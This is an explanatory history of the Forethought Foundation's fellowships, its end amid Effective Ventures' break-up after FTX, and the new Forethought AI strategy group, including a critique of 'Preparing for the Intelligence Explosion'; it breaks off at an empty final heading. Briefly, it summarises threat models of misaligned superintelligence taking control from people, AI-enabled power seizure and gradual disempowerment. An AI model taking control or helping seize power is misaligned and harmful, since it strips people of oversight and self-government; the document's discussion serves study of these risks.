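# How the Forethought Foundation Ended and Forethought Became an AI Strategy Research Group

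## What the Forethought Foundation was set up to do, 2018 to 2022

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was a small organisation in Oxford that funded academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how people can do the most good with limited resources. The philosopher William MacAskill started it in 2018, and it ended in 2024. A new team then took over its name and its legal and administrative base. That group, called Forethought, launched publicly in March 2025 and studies how the world should prepare for AI far more capable than people.

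### Effective altruism, longtermism and the institute in Oxford

The Foundation came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. William MacAskill helped build the movement and cofounded Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to the *Press* page of his website.

Global priorities research is the academic side of the same search. Oxford University's centre for it, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), opened in early 2018. *Update on the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) activities*, GPI's report on the academic year 2018-19, framed the field around one question: what should someone do with a given amount of resources, if the aim is to do the most good? Economists have methods for comparing uses of resources, and philosophers argue about what counts as good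 and for whom, so the two disciplines supplied most of the researchers.

In that first year GPI settled on longtermism as its main subject. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks today. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 as a name for a group of people who had until then mostly been identified by their interest in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The basic argument for longtermism is that future people count morally as much as people alive today, there could be a vast number of them, and what we do now can make their lives better or worse.

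Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended a stronger thesis at GPI. They argued that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best given what we know beforehand is one of the fairly small set with the best expected effects on the very long run. If that is right, we can often ignore the nearer effects when choosing between options. An obvious objection is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, so short-run effects may still determine which option is best. Christian Tarsney, also at GPI, worked out a precise version of this objection. The Foundation wanted more academics to join debates like this.

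### The plan of December 2018

MacAskill announced the Foundation on 4 December 2018 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, according to the EA Forum wiki's *Forethought Foundation* entry. It was meant to complement GPI, which ran programmes for researchers who came to Oxford, by supporting academics elsewhere. It would also take over some of GPI's routine tasks, such as looking after visitors, to save GPI staff time. MacAskill and the assistant director, Laura Pomarius, wanted to fund work that defended longtermism, criticised it, or drew out its implications for decisions today. They were also open to research that mattered for the very long run without discussing longtermism.

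The team consisted of MacAskill as director, Pomarius, and two research fellows, Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics. Their budget for 2019 and 2020 was £1.12 million to £1.47 million. This included £300,000 for staff and contractors, £170,000 for offices, travel, software and training, and £650,000 to £1 million for programmes, mainly fellowships, doctoral scholarships and small research grants. They had raised £450,000 by the time of the announcement. The budget excluded larger research grants because they planned to recommend those projects directly to big donors.

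The managers of the EA Meta Fund, a pool of donations for projects that strengthen the movement, gave the Foundation a further $64,000 in March 2019. In EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), they made a fuller case for the Foundation than its own announcement had. They described it as an attempt to build an academic research field, and argued that academic papers convey arguments more accurately than talks or blog posts, that papers last, and that other scholars build on them. They also expected the work to be slow and expensive, since leading journals might accept only a few such papers a year. The Foundation received another £278,488 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, as recorded in *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*. The Foundation was the junior partner to GPI, which had received £5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and private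 donors by the time of its 2018-19 report.

The Foundation also had no legal entity of its own. It was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity later renamed Effective Ventures (EV), which served as its legal home under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. MacAskill and Pomarius planned to set up an independent UK charity in 2019, but this did not happen. The Foundation was still a project of the Centre in March 2021, and a later job advert, *Research and Executive Assistant*, still described leaving EV as a plan. The Foundation was therefore still a project of EV when EV began to break up.

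### The Global Priorities Fellowship

The Foundation planned to give much of its programme money to students. It opened the first round in November 2018 by advertising the *Global Priorities Fellowship* on a philosophy jobs board. Full-time master's and doctoral students could apply from any country, at any stage of their degree, and without experience in global priorities research. Fellows would receive £5,000 a year from September 2019 and could extend the fellowship until they finished their degree. The Foundation encouraged them to spend the stipend on research costs such as conference fees and computers. It also planned a yearly workshop in Oxford with more senior researchers and offered sessions with a productivity coach.

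The fellowship's £5,000 a year was not enough to live on, but fellows could also enter a separate competition for full doctoral funding. The competition was open only to them, and the Foundation told them they would have a good chance.

The advert gave sample questions for philosophers, none of which concerned AI. How bad would human extinction be, and how much of that is due to lost welfare rather than lost art and science? Should we expect any sufficiently good civilisation to converge on the correct moral view? Is it right to maximise expected value when that means pursuing a tiny probability of an enormous benefit?

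The Foundation advertised five places but took on many more fellows. Fourteen from the 2019 intake returned for a second year, and the Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* page for that cohort has a short biography of each. Ten worked in economics or a related field, including Trammell, who was already on the staff, and four worked in philosophy. Their subjects ranged from anti-poverty policy and public goods to ethics in an infinite universe and voting rights for future generations. None listed AI as a research interest.

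By 2022, the Foundation and GPI ran a single application process for the fellowship and GPI's Early Career Conference Programme, a four-week summer visit to Oxford under a GPI supervisor. The stipend was still £5,000, but fellows now received it for one year with a possible second, whereas the first fellows could renew until they graduated. Postdoctoral researchers could join without a stipend. GPI's listed benefits for that year no longer included a route to full doctoral funding. Everyone GPI accepted for the summer visit became a fellow unless they opted out, so the Foundation was now paying stipends to GPI's student visitors.

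In 2023 the two schemes merged into the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, which ran from 12 June to 7 July. The Institute hosted and supervised the fellows, and the Foundation provided the £5,000. The merged fellowship required four weeks in Oxford, whereas under the 2018 plan a student in Melbourne or New Haven could hold the original fellowship with little more than a short trip there each year.

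The 2022 cohort best shows what the Foundation was supporting just before things changed. Its *Global Priorities Fellows* page for that year lists 37 people: about 19 in economics, 15 in philosophy or related fields, and one each in politics, psychology and law. If everyone except the one postdoctoral fellow drew a stipend, the stipends totalled £180,000 that year. A little under a third of the biographies mention the long run, future generations or existential risk. For example, Karri Heikkinen worked on longtermism and population ethics, and Maximilian Maier on the psychology of existential risk. Many others were doing good mainstream work less closely connected to the field, on discrimination, monetary economics, earthquake risk management or clinical trial methods.

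Six of the 37 fellows' biographies mention AI, automation or artificial agents, but most of those six fellows worked on questions far from what happens when machines outthink people. Caleb Maresca applied machine learning to investment portfolios. Eric Donald studied, among other things, how the tax system should respond to automation. Jen Semler worked on whether artificial systems can be moral agents, Paul de Font-Reaulx had a side interest in how such agents might represent norms, and Fergus McCormack listed AI among several interests. Only Nicholas Emery-Xu, who studied machine learning's effects on growth and the dangers of technology races, was close to what Forethought would later do. The biographies are only a few lines each, so some fellows may have cared about AI without saying so. Still, little on the page in 2022 suggested that the Foundation would turn to AI.

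### MacAskill's own work and *What We Owe the Future*

The Foundation also supported its director. In March 2021 it advertised for a chief of staff, an executive assistant and one or more research fellows. The chief of staff would manage the team and advise MacAskill on strategy and productivity, and the assistant would handle his meetings, media and copy-editing. The research fellows would have more freedom, and could write for other researchers or a broader audience. According to the EA Forum wiki, the Foundation had three main research areas as of March 2022: longtermism, the mitigation of global catastrophic risk, and affecting the long-run future. AI could fall under the second but was not listed separately.

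By the time of the advert for an assistant, the Foundation described its purpose more broadly. It said it promoted effective altruism and longtermism in the media and in person, as well as supporting research, and it listed writing and promoting *What We Owe the Future* as its recent work. MacAskill and Pomarius had not included a book for the general public among their projects in 2018.

In *What We Owe the Future*, published by Basic Books in August 2022, MacAskill argued that people can improve the long-term future by averting permanent catastrophes or by changing the values and institutions that shape civilisation while it lasts. The second approach depends on his claim that moral progress was not inevitable and that slavery, for example, might never have been abolished. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, might cause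 what he called lock-in, in which a single system of values persists for an extremely long time. The book also ranks engineered pathogens and AGI that pursues the wrong aims among the gravest threats of extinction.

MacAskill was already taking AI seriously in 2022, when it barely featured in the fellows' work. But the book's advice on AGI was cautious, recommending that people learn more and keep their options open. For pandemics or climate change, MacAskill thought people could take actions that were good on almost any view.

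### What came of it

Fellows and staff produced the kind of work the Foundation had hoped for. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists Hayden Wilkinson's defence of "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain smaller one, published in *Ethics* in 2022. Tyler John wrote with MacAskill on reforming political institutions for the sake of the long term, Leora Sung published on time bias and altruism in *Mind*, and David Rhys Bernard and two colleagues worked on estimating a policy's long-term effects before the long-term data exist. It is unclear how much of this work the Foundation caused, since several of these people were already working on such questions when they applied. Harry Lloyd, a fellow in 2022, also had a paper on time discounting in GPI's series in 2021.

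Some fellows have since moved into work on AI. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist in the first cohort, now investigates AI grants for the philanthropic adviser Longview, according to Longview's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* page. Brian Jabarian, from the same cohort, studies the economic effects of AI, with a post at Carnegie Mellon University from September 2026, according to Jabarian's website. Others stayed closer to the original subject, including Fırat Akova, who wrote a doctoral thesis on effective altruism, according to PhilPeople's *Fırat Akova* profile.

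Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the EA Forum, was harsher in *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* (December 2025). Bouchard asked for one practical proposal that had good evidence behind it and that people could act on soon. Longtermists had to have been the first to propose it, in 2017 or later, and concern for the near term could not already justify it. Bouchard found none, and said in the discussion that followed that the Foundation had not found one either in its six years.

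The Foundation's best candidate was probably patient philanthropy, which Trammell studied. Donors would set up trusts that grow for centuries before anyone spends the money. Bouchard objected that within 500 years such funds would hold between 40% and all of society's wealth, which no society would or should accept, and that the proposal did not specify what the money was for.

Most of the replies defended longtermism but didn't address the Foundation. One commenter thought the 2017 cut-off was arbitrary, since it excluded all the earlier work on existential risk only because that work predated the word "longtermism". Another argued that longtermism is useful if it changes how we rank things we already knew how to do, for example by putting the prevention of engineered pandemics above global development. On this view, novelty matters only to someone deciding whether to fund more research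 into longtermism. This is a good defence of longtermism, but it does little to defend the Foundation, which existed to fund that research.

The Foundation is better judged as an attempt to build an academic field, an argument nobody in the thread seems to have made. EA Funds had backed it in 2019 on that understanding, expecting a few good papers a year and a long wait. By that standard, the articles in *Ethics* and *Mind* count for a good deal and the missing intervention matters less. This is only a partial defence, because the founding plan also included working out what a long-term view implies for decisions today. A field also needs an institutional home, and GPI closed at the end of July 2025. That leaves global priorities research to academics at various other universities, including some of the Foundation's former fellows.

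## How the fellowships ended and the focus moved to AI, late 2022 to mid-2024

In 2022 the Foundation expected to carry on much as before. Two years later its fellowships had stopped, and a new team was using its name and its place inside EV to study how the world should handle superintelligent AI. Nobody seems to have announced the change at the time, so the best source is the paragraph or two that EV's trustees wrote about the project each year.

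### The last fellows

The Forethought Foundation invited applications for a 2023 cohort on the page that introduced its 2022 fellows. The merged programme in Oxford ran in 2023, but the Foundation does not appear to have run a separate one. There seems to be no public list of the 2023 fellows, so it is unclear how many took part or whether they all received a stipend. The Global Priorities Institute had advertised £5,000 from the Foundation as still "to be confirmed".

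GPI expected the programme to continue. It told applicants that they would return to Oxford the following June for a reunion and meet the next cohort. But there is no known later round funded by the Foundation. The merger probably made it easy for the Foundation to withdraw, because GPI already hosted and supervised the fellows and the Foundation only had to decline to fund another year.

### FTX and the break-up of Effective Ventures

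By then the Foundation's host, EV, was in trouble. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a US jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, had been one of EV's larger donors. EV consisted of two linked charities, EV UK in Britain and EV US in the United States. EV UK alone received about £4.2 million from the FTX Foundation over the two years to June 2023, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023*. One of EV UK's trustees was also the FTX Foundation's chief executive.

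The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a formal inquiry into EV UK in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024, so the inquiry was open throughout the period when the fellowships ended and the AI work began. In EV UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*, the trustees reported that the Commission found they had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds and met their legal duties.

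In November 2023, EV UK settled for £3,340,021 with the FTX bankruptcy estate, which was recovering money for the exchange's creditors. Zachary Robinson, the head of EV US, wrote in Effective Ventures' *EV updates* on 13 December 2023 that the two EV charities together paid $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. EV UK paid its share from FTX money it had set aside for the purpose, so the settlement did not come out of the Foundation's funds. A law firm hired by EV found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud.

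MacAskill had been on EV UK's board for eleven years. In 2023 he said he would step down once the charity had recruited more trustees, and that he wanted to distance himself from the idea that he was effective altruism's spokesman. He planned to spend the following year researching global priorities, particularly in light of recent progress in AI, which he called astonishing and terrifying. He also planned to keep arguing for effective altruism in public. He left the board on 21 September 2023.

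Two months later the trustees decided to break up the charity. Every project that EV UK housed would spin out into a separate legal entity, and the trustees expected EV UK to close in 2025 or later. Robinson announced the plan alongside the settlements and thought it would take one to two years. He argued that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation more obvious, and that many of the projects were now well established and would do better with their own structures. Some readers suspected that the Charity Commission had forced the decision. EV's Rob Gledhill, who became head of EV UK a few weeks later, denied this and also denied that EV was acting in anticipation of anything the Commission might do.

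Leaving had been the Foundation's plan from the start, so this was less of a shock than it might have been. Now the project had to leave, and whoever ran it would need to set up a board, a bank account and a legal identity.

### From promoting a book to studying superintelligence

The AI work was already under way by the time of that decision. The trustees of Effective Ventures UK still gave the project a broad purpose in their report for the year to June 2023, and most of the achievements they listed were promotional. Staff had publicised the paperback of *What We Owe the Future* and its translations in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland, and found media opportunities for public figures who could talk about effective altruism. The trustees also mentioned research on new topics in AI governance. They did not mention the fellowships, although the Oxford programme was due to start that June.

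Their aims for the next year were similarly mixed. The project would research AI and global priorities, and would help public figures promote its ideas. AI had become a regular part of the work, but it was still one of several.

A year later the trustees of Effective Ventures UK wrote that the project had historically had a broad focus, but that in the year to June 2024 it had worked mainly on longtermist ideas, especially how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. After exploratory research, the staff decided to make this the project's "new central focus". They recruited new people, including an executive director, and worked on a draft research agenda. The trustees also reported new translations of the book. They promised a larger research team, publications and collaborations for the coming year, but no fellowships or grants to students.

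The decision is hard to date more closely. The earlier report, which the trustees signed on 8 March 2024, is only weak evidence that AI was not yet the central focus that month, because parts of it were already out of date. The trustees were still expecting new trustees in "early 2024", for example, although two had joined in February. The plans for the Foundation could easily have been several months old too. The trustees signed the later report on 11 March 2025, the day Forethought launched publicly. By then they knew how the exploratory research had turned out, so they may have described the decision with hindsight. The staff could therefore have made the decision between about autumn 2023 and June 2024. Forethought's founders date the start of their own team to mid-2024, which fits the later end of that range.

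### What happened to the money

EV UK kept the Foundation's money in a restricted fund, so it could spend the money only on the purposes donors had given it for. The figures below are rounded.

| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Transfer from another EV project | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £1.09m | £1.96m | none | −£0.10m |
| 2023 | £1.54m | £1.73m | £1.32m | £1.02m |
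| 2024 | −£0.15m | £0.60m | none | £0.28m |

Spending fell by almost two thirds in the year to June 2024. Ending the fellowships can explain only a small part of the fall, since stipends for the large 2022 cohort came to about £180,000 and total spending fell by more than £1.1 million. The Foundation had also been promoting *What We Owe the Future*, and the end of that campaign probably explains some of the fall. The trustees did not break the spending down, so it is unclear what explains the rest.

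The £1.32 million transfer in the year to June 2023 was a swap. The Centre for Effective Altruism, another project in the same charity, gave the Foundation that sum in Britain, and the Foundation gave the Centre an equal amount within EV US. The Foundation therefore seems to have had a good deal of money in America, and the British accounts don't show all of its finances.

The negative income for 2024 is probably not a mistake. In Effective Ventures UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, the trustees explained that they recorded some charges for central services as reductions in a project's income rather than as spending. If they did the same a year earlier, the Foundation's share could have exceeded the money it raised. Several other EV funds also had negative income in 2024, including those for Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute.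 Either way, the project raised little new money in Britain and relied mostly on its reserves.

### Closure or change of focus?

EV UK's trustees treated this as one project that changed direction. Their reports for both years called it Forethought and covered its AI research and its book promotion under the same heading. The fund also stayed open. As late as June 2025, four months after the project had left the charity, EV UK still listed it as "Forethought Foundation" and described it as supporting global priorities research and promoting longtermism.

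The founders of the new group, however, called it a new team and a new project when they launched in March 2025, built out of the old Foundation to help get their operations started. When someone on the EA Forum asked whether the Foundation had stopped operating, the founders replied that in most relevant senses it had. Its fellowships and public presence had been wound down, and the remaining continuity was mainly legal and administrative.

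MacAskill has also written as though the old Foundation and the new group were separate. He once said that Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, had not funded Forethought. Good Ventures lists a grant to the old Foundation on its website, so his statement is true only if he meant the new group.

These accounts are compatible. Trustees have to keep track of money and legal responsibility, and the Foundation's fund did not need to close when its staff stopped supporting students and took up AI, as long as donors' conditions still allowed the spending. Its purpose of using scarce resources to improve the world as much as possible is broad enough to cover either activity. The founders were talking about people and activities, most of which had changed. The main exception was MacAskill, who was involved in both the Foundation and the AI research group.

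When the trustees thought a project was closing, they said so. In the same report in which they described the Foundation's new central focus, they wrote that in March 2024 "a decision was made to wind down" Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that EV UK had bought for workshops and conferences, and to put it up for sale. They evidently did not think the Foundation was closing in the same way. Wytham Abbey was a building with a single use, so once the conferences stopped, it could only be sold. The Foundation still had a name, staff contracts and some money that a new team could use. The trustees' wording is good evidence that the legal project survived, but little evidence of whether its original work did.

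For anyone hoping to apply for a fellowship, the change amounted to a closure. The Foundation had mainly supported academics at other institutions, whereas Forethought was going to employ its own researchers. I would not call that a change of focus, as I would if the Foundation had started a fellowship for economists studying AI.

### Why it happened

Neither MacAskill nor anyone else involved appears to have published an account of what the fellowships achieved, what they cost and why they ended. The organisations have explained why they wanted to work on AI. MacAskill pointed to the pace of progress in 2023, and the founders later argued that AI might soon transform the world and that society was not ready.

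An interest in AI is the best-supported reason for the new subject, and the order of events fits it. The Foundation was doing research on AI governance by June 2023, five months before EV's trustees decided to break up the charity. 80,000 Hours, another EV project, also revised its strategy in light of what the trustees called recent technological developments. But an interest in AI doesn't explain why the fellowships ended, since the Foundation could have kept them and asked for applicants who worked on AI, as a few of its 2022 fellows already did.

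EV's break-up explains the timing better than it explains the new direction. Anyone who has to create a new legal entity, recruit a board and persuade donors to fund it will naturally ask whether the old programme is worth the effort. But Giving What We Can, Longview and the Centre for the Governance of AI all left the same charity and kept their existing missions. The break-up may also help explain why the new team took over an old project instead of starting a new one. EV UK was closing, and its trustees did not intend to take on new projects once the existing ones had left.

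There is little evidence that FTX's collapse ended the fellowships by leaving the Foundation without money. The trustees named several projects that the collapse had damaged, including Project Solve, which lost its only source of funding and shut down, but they did not name the Foundation. In April 2023, five months after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy recommended the £278,488 grant to the Foundation to promote academic research on global priorities, so at least one major donor was still willing to fund this kind of academic work. Two months later the Foundation had more than £1 million in Britain, enough to cover the 2022 stipends more than five times over, though it also had staff to pay and donors may have earmarked some of the money.

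The grant does not settle the matter, because it was worth less than a sixth of what the Foundation spent that year. EV UK's total income also fell from £62.0 million to £31.7 million in the year to June 2024, although a few projects left that year and took their donors with them. While a worried director might well have cut the fellowships to make the reserves last, if money had been the main problem, the obvious response would have been to offer fewer fellowships, at £5,000 each, rather than to set up a new research team with an executive director.

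MacAskill's change of role may have mattered more. The Foundation had always existed partly to support his work. In 2023 he wanted to be less of a public face for the movement and to spend more time on research, with AI as his main concern. A group of AI researchers suited that plan much better than a programme of student stipends and media appearances. This is an inference, and he has not given it as the reason. But it explains both why the fellowships ended and why the focus moved to AI, while neither the lost FTX money nor the break-up of EV explains both on its own.

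## The new Forethought and the case it made for itself, mid-2024 to March 2025

The new group grew out of a collection of Google Docs. Its founders ran seminars on the ideas in them, and the seminars developed into an organisation. The founders announced Forethought on the EA Forum on 11 March 2025, calling it an AI macrostrategy group, meaning it would study the largest strategic questions about how advanced AI will arrive and what people should do beforehand.

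Forethought had four cofounders. Max Dalton, the director, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism and had been a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to The Org's *Max Dalton*. Tom Davidson had written reports at Open Philanthropy on when very advanced AI might arrive. Amrit Sidhu-Brar took charge of operations. MacAskill had been an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. He had directed the Foundation, but at Forethought he became a senior research fellow.

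The founders kept the old name because they couldn't find one they liked better. They said they had considered about 500, and apologised for the confusion.

### Why they thought the world needed it

The founders expected AI systems to take over most AI research, and their estimates of the most likely date ranged from two to eight years away. The most likely date can be much earlier than the date by which someone gives even odds, because the possible delays stretch over decades. They thought that after AI took over this research, technology might advance far faster than it does now, and that society was not ready.

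Much of the existing work on advanced AI was about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The founders thought many other problems were especially neglected, such as how to govern an automated army or what rights to give digital beings.

They also thought longtermists had concentrated too much on avoiding extinction and other permanent catastrophes, and that reaching a future close to the best possible might matter even more than surviving. They planned to work out the features of a "viatopia", their word for a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future. This part of the plan was closest to the Foundation's old interests, but the launch announcement contained little argument for it.

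In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had changed his mind and now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In 2017 he had written sceptically about the claim that we live at an unusually important moment in history, because that would be a striking coincidence and technological progress had been steady for a century. People call this kind of reasoning the outside view. The inside view starts from whatever is driving a trend, as when a few people in January 2020 took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously.

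MacAskill had been informally checking which approach predicted better, and he thought the inside view had done so on the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and AI. This is weak evidence on its own. He picked the cases himself, wished he had kept score more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, did not share many of his views. His other arguments were stronger. AI models were doing well on tests of machine learning research, the skill that matters most for speeding up AI. Companies were also rapidly raising their investment in AI, which can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually large advances.

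He also gave a more personal reason. In 2012 and 2013 he had attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them "pie-in-the-sky". The ideas became enormously influential, and he hoped early work on other AI problems could have the same effect.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse made the full argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper they published on the day of the launch. They argued that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They asked readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think or pass laws any faster, so they would make worse decisions.

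The argument starts with the world's research workforce, which grows by only about 4% a year. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, and better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as effective. Together, these gains exceeded tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that developers could use such a gain to run ten times as many copies of a model instead of building a smarter one. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold (10 × 2.5) every year.

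They described this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. That makes the gap sound bigger than it needs to. AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort would double about 80 times as often.

This fast growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within twenty years, and might do so within a few. They then set out two scenarios for the following decade.

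| Growth per year | Early 2025 | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5× | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 5× | 25× |
| Human researchers | 1.04× | 1.04× | 1.04× |

The aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI. They gave such a loop roughly even odds of speeding up progress. The conservative scenario does not include it.

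More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. They duplicate each other's work, and they find the easy ideas first. To allow for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrowed a model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work and 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, technology is about 3.5 times better.

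To fit the century into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, they estimated that effort would have to double roughly every year. In their conservative scenario it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which they converted into more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation exactly, effort has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, and fivefold growth yields about 280 years of progress, still far more than the century required.

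The weakest part is probably the conservative scenario, in which algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient every year even though training compute stops growing and there is no software feedback loop. In an earlier projection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse had algorithms improving only twofold a year while training compute kept growing, because they assumed the two would slow down together. If algorithms stopped improving along with training compute, the only remaining growth would be the yearly doubling in computing power for running AI. That amounts to about a thousandfold increase over the decade, roughly the minimum they said a century of progress requires.

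The result also depends on the economic model. Philip Trammell, formerly of the Foundation, suggested a version in which some research depends on experiments that can only be done one after another, so beyond a certain point extra researchers add almost nothing. Here, ten million times the research effort raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, only a little above the 15% needed. That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse conceded in a footnote that on this model "the case no longer seems clear".

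In the main text they accounted for laboratory work by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. They argued that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine, and that AI could design much better experiments. This may hold for average progress across fields, but it helps less with particular dangers. A new bioweapon, for example, requires progress in biology, which progress in mathematics can't replace.

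At one point the paper also mistakenly puts the growth in AI research effort under its cautious projection at ten billion-fold, when its table gives ten million-fold. The smaller figure is still well above 10,000-fold, so the conclusion holds, but by a margin a thousand times smaller than the paper implied.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the best objections were that AI that can really do a scientist's job might be far off, or that people might decide to slow AI development. Countries have held back from human cloning without a world government to make them, and there was a global outcry when He Jiankui edited the genes of twins in China. MacAskill thought a similar slowdown was plausible for AI, and he favoured slowing the intelligence explosion himself. But he expected that the pressure to go ahead would keep building as the technology became cheaper and more countries could use it.

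### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed many problems that would follow, which they called "grand challenges". They set a low threshold: a development counts as a grand challenge if the way people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between extinction and an ideal civilisation.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" first covers the risk of AI systems taking control from people, but only briefly, because others had already written so much about it. It spends longer on weapons. By its calculation, one armed drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. The paper also warns that AI could strengthen dictators. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, but an automated army could be completely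 loyal. Such a regime could also preserve its values for an extremely long time by replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a loyal model.

The rest of the list covers the welfare and rights of digital minds, who gets the resources in space, competition that rewards the least careful, and highly persuasive AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also included opportunities that people might waste, such as enough wealth for everyone to live very well, and allowed for problems nobody has thought of yet.

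Forethought's staff disagreed about which of these mattered most. A reader of the launch announcement asked about gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one job after another to AI until they have little influence left. One team member replied that two colleagues were pretty worried about it. The team member was less convinced, partly because people would probably see the worst versions coming and stop them. Another commenter answered that seeing them coming isn't enough, because each company or country may still gain by going along. That seems right to me, and MacAskill and Moorhouse described the same kind of race in their section on competition.

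The obvious objection to preparing for all this is that most of it can wait, because superintelligent AI will either be badly misaligned and take over, in which case the other problems won't matter, or be aligned and able to solve them for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where there is little point in searching by hand if AI will soon do it much better.

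But some problems arrive before superintelligence exists. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence when it came. Some opportunities also disappear early. Countries were already settling norms on autonomous weapons, for example, and were likely to make major agreements about outer space by around 2027. People can also help governments use good AI advice sooner, for instance by fixing procurement rules now.

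They also argued that the United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will develop it first, since most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a one in five chance of getting all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. The argument is clever, but it only works if the agreement still binds the winner, who would by then be very hard to force into anything. The argument about seizing power is much stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

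### From outside academics to in-house researchers

At launch, the founders planned to write for specialists in think tanks, AI companies and government. Forethought's *About us* page now also lists the general public as an audience. Forethought publishes its work mostly as reports on its website. The table compares the new group at its launch with the Foundation.

| | The Foundation, 2018 to 2024 | Forethought at its launch |
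|---|---|---|
| Question | How can people do the most good with limited resources, especially for the long-run future? | How should the world handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI? |
| Method | Paying stipends and grants, with some research and book promotion by its own staff | Doing research in-house |
| People supported | Mostly graduate students in philosophy and economics at other institutions | Its own researchers |
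| Audience | Academics, and later the general public | AI specialists in companies, think tanks and government |
| Outputs | Journal articles, working papers and *What We Owe the Future* | Reports, mostly on its own website |
| Size | Four staff in 2018; 37 fellows in 2022 | Four cofounders and a few other staff |
| Funding | Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and other donors | Two unnamed wealthy donors |

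The biggest change was in whom the organisation paid. Forethought planned to stay small and hire a few people with excellent records on hard questions about AI. Senior researchers could still follow their own instincts and publish freely, and the founders said there was no official view they had to follow.

In-house reports also suit the founders' timelines better, because anyone who thinks AI may do most AI research within two to eight years can't wait long for journal referees. The founders don't seem to have given this as a reason. A drawback of publishing in-house is that reports don't have to get past a sceptical journal editor.

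The founders named two groups whose work they hoped to continue. The first was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI. Oxford University closed it on 16 April 2024, and the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy. The second was Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, where Davidson and others had written long reports on AI timelines. Open Philanthropy had since merged it into another research team.

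Both had supported work on big questions about AI without requiring ordinary academic papers or policy briefs, so there was a real gap to fill. But the project's staff were already researching AI governance by June 2023, so FHI's closure can't have prompted its initial turn towards AI.

Forethought's later fundraising page, *Donate*, adds GPI to the list of organisations that no longer exist. The founders had not mentioned GPI in their launch announcement, when it was still open. GPI was also a less obvious model for the new group, since it did academic philosophy and economics much as the Foundation's fellows had.

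### Money and the move out of Effective Ventures

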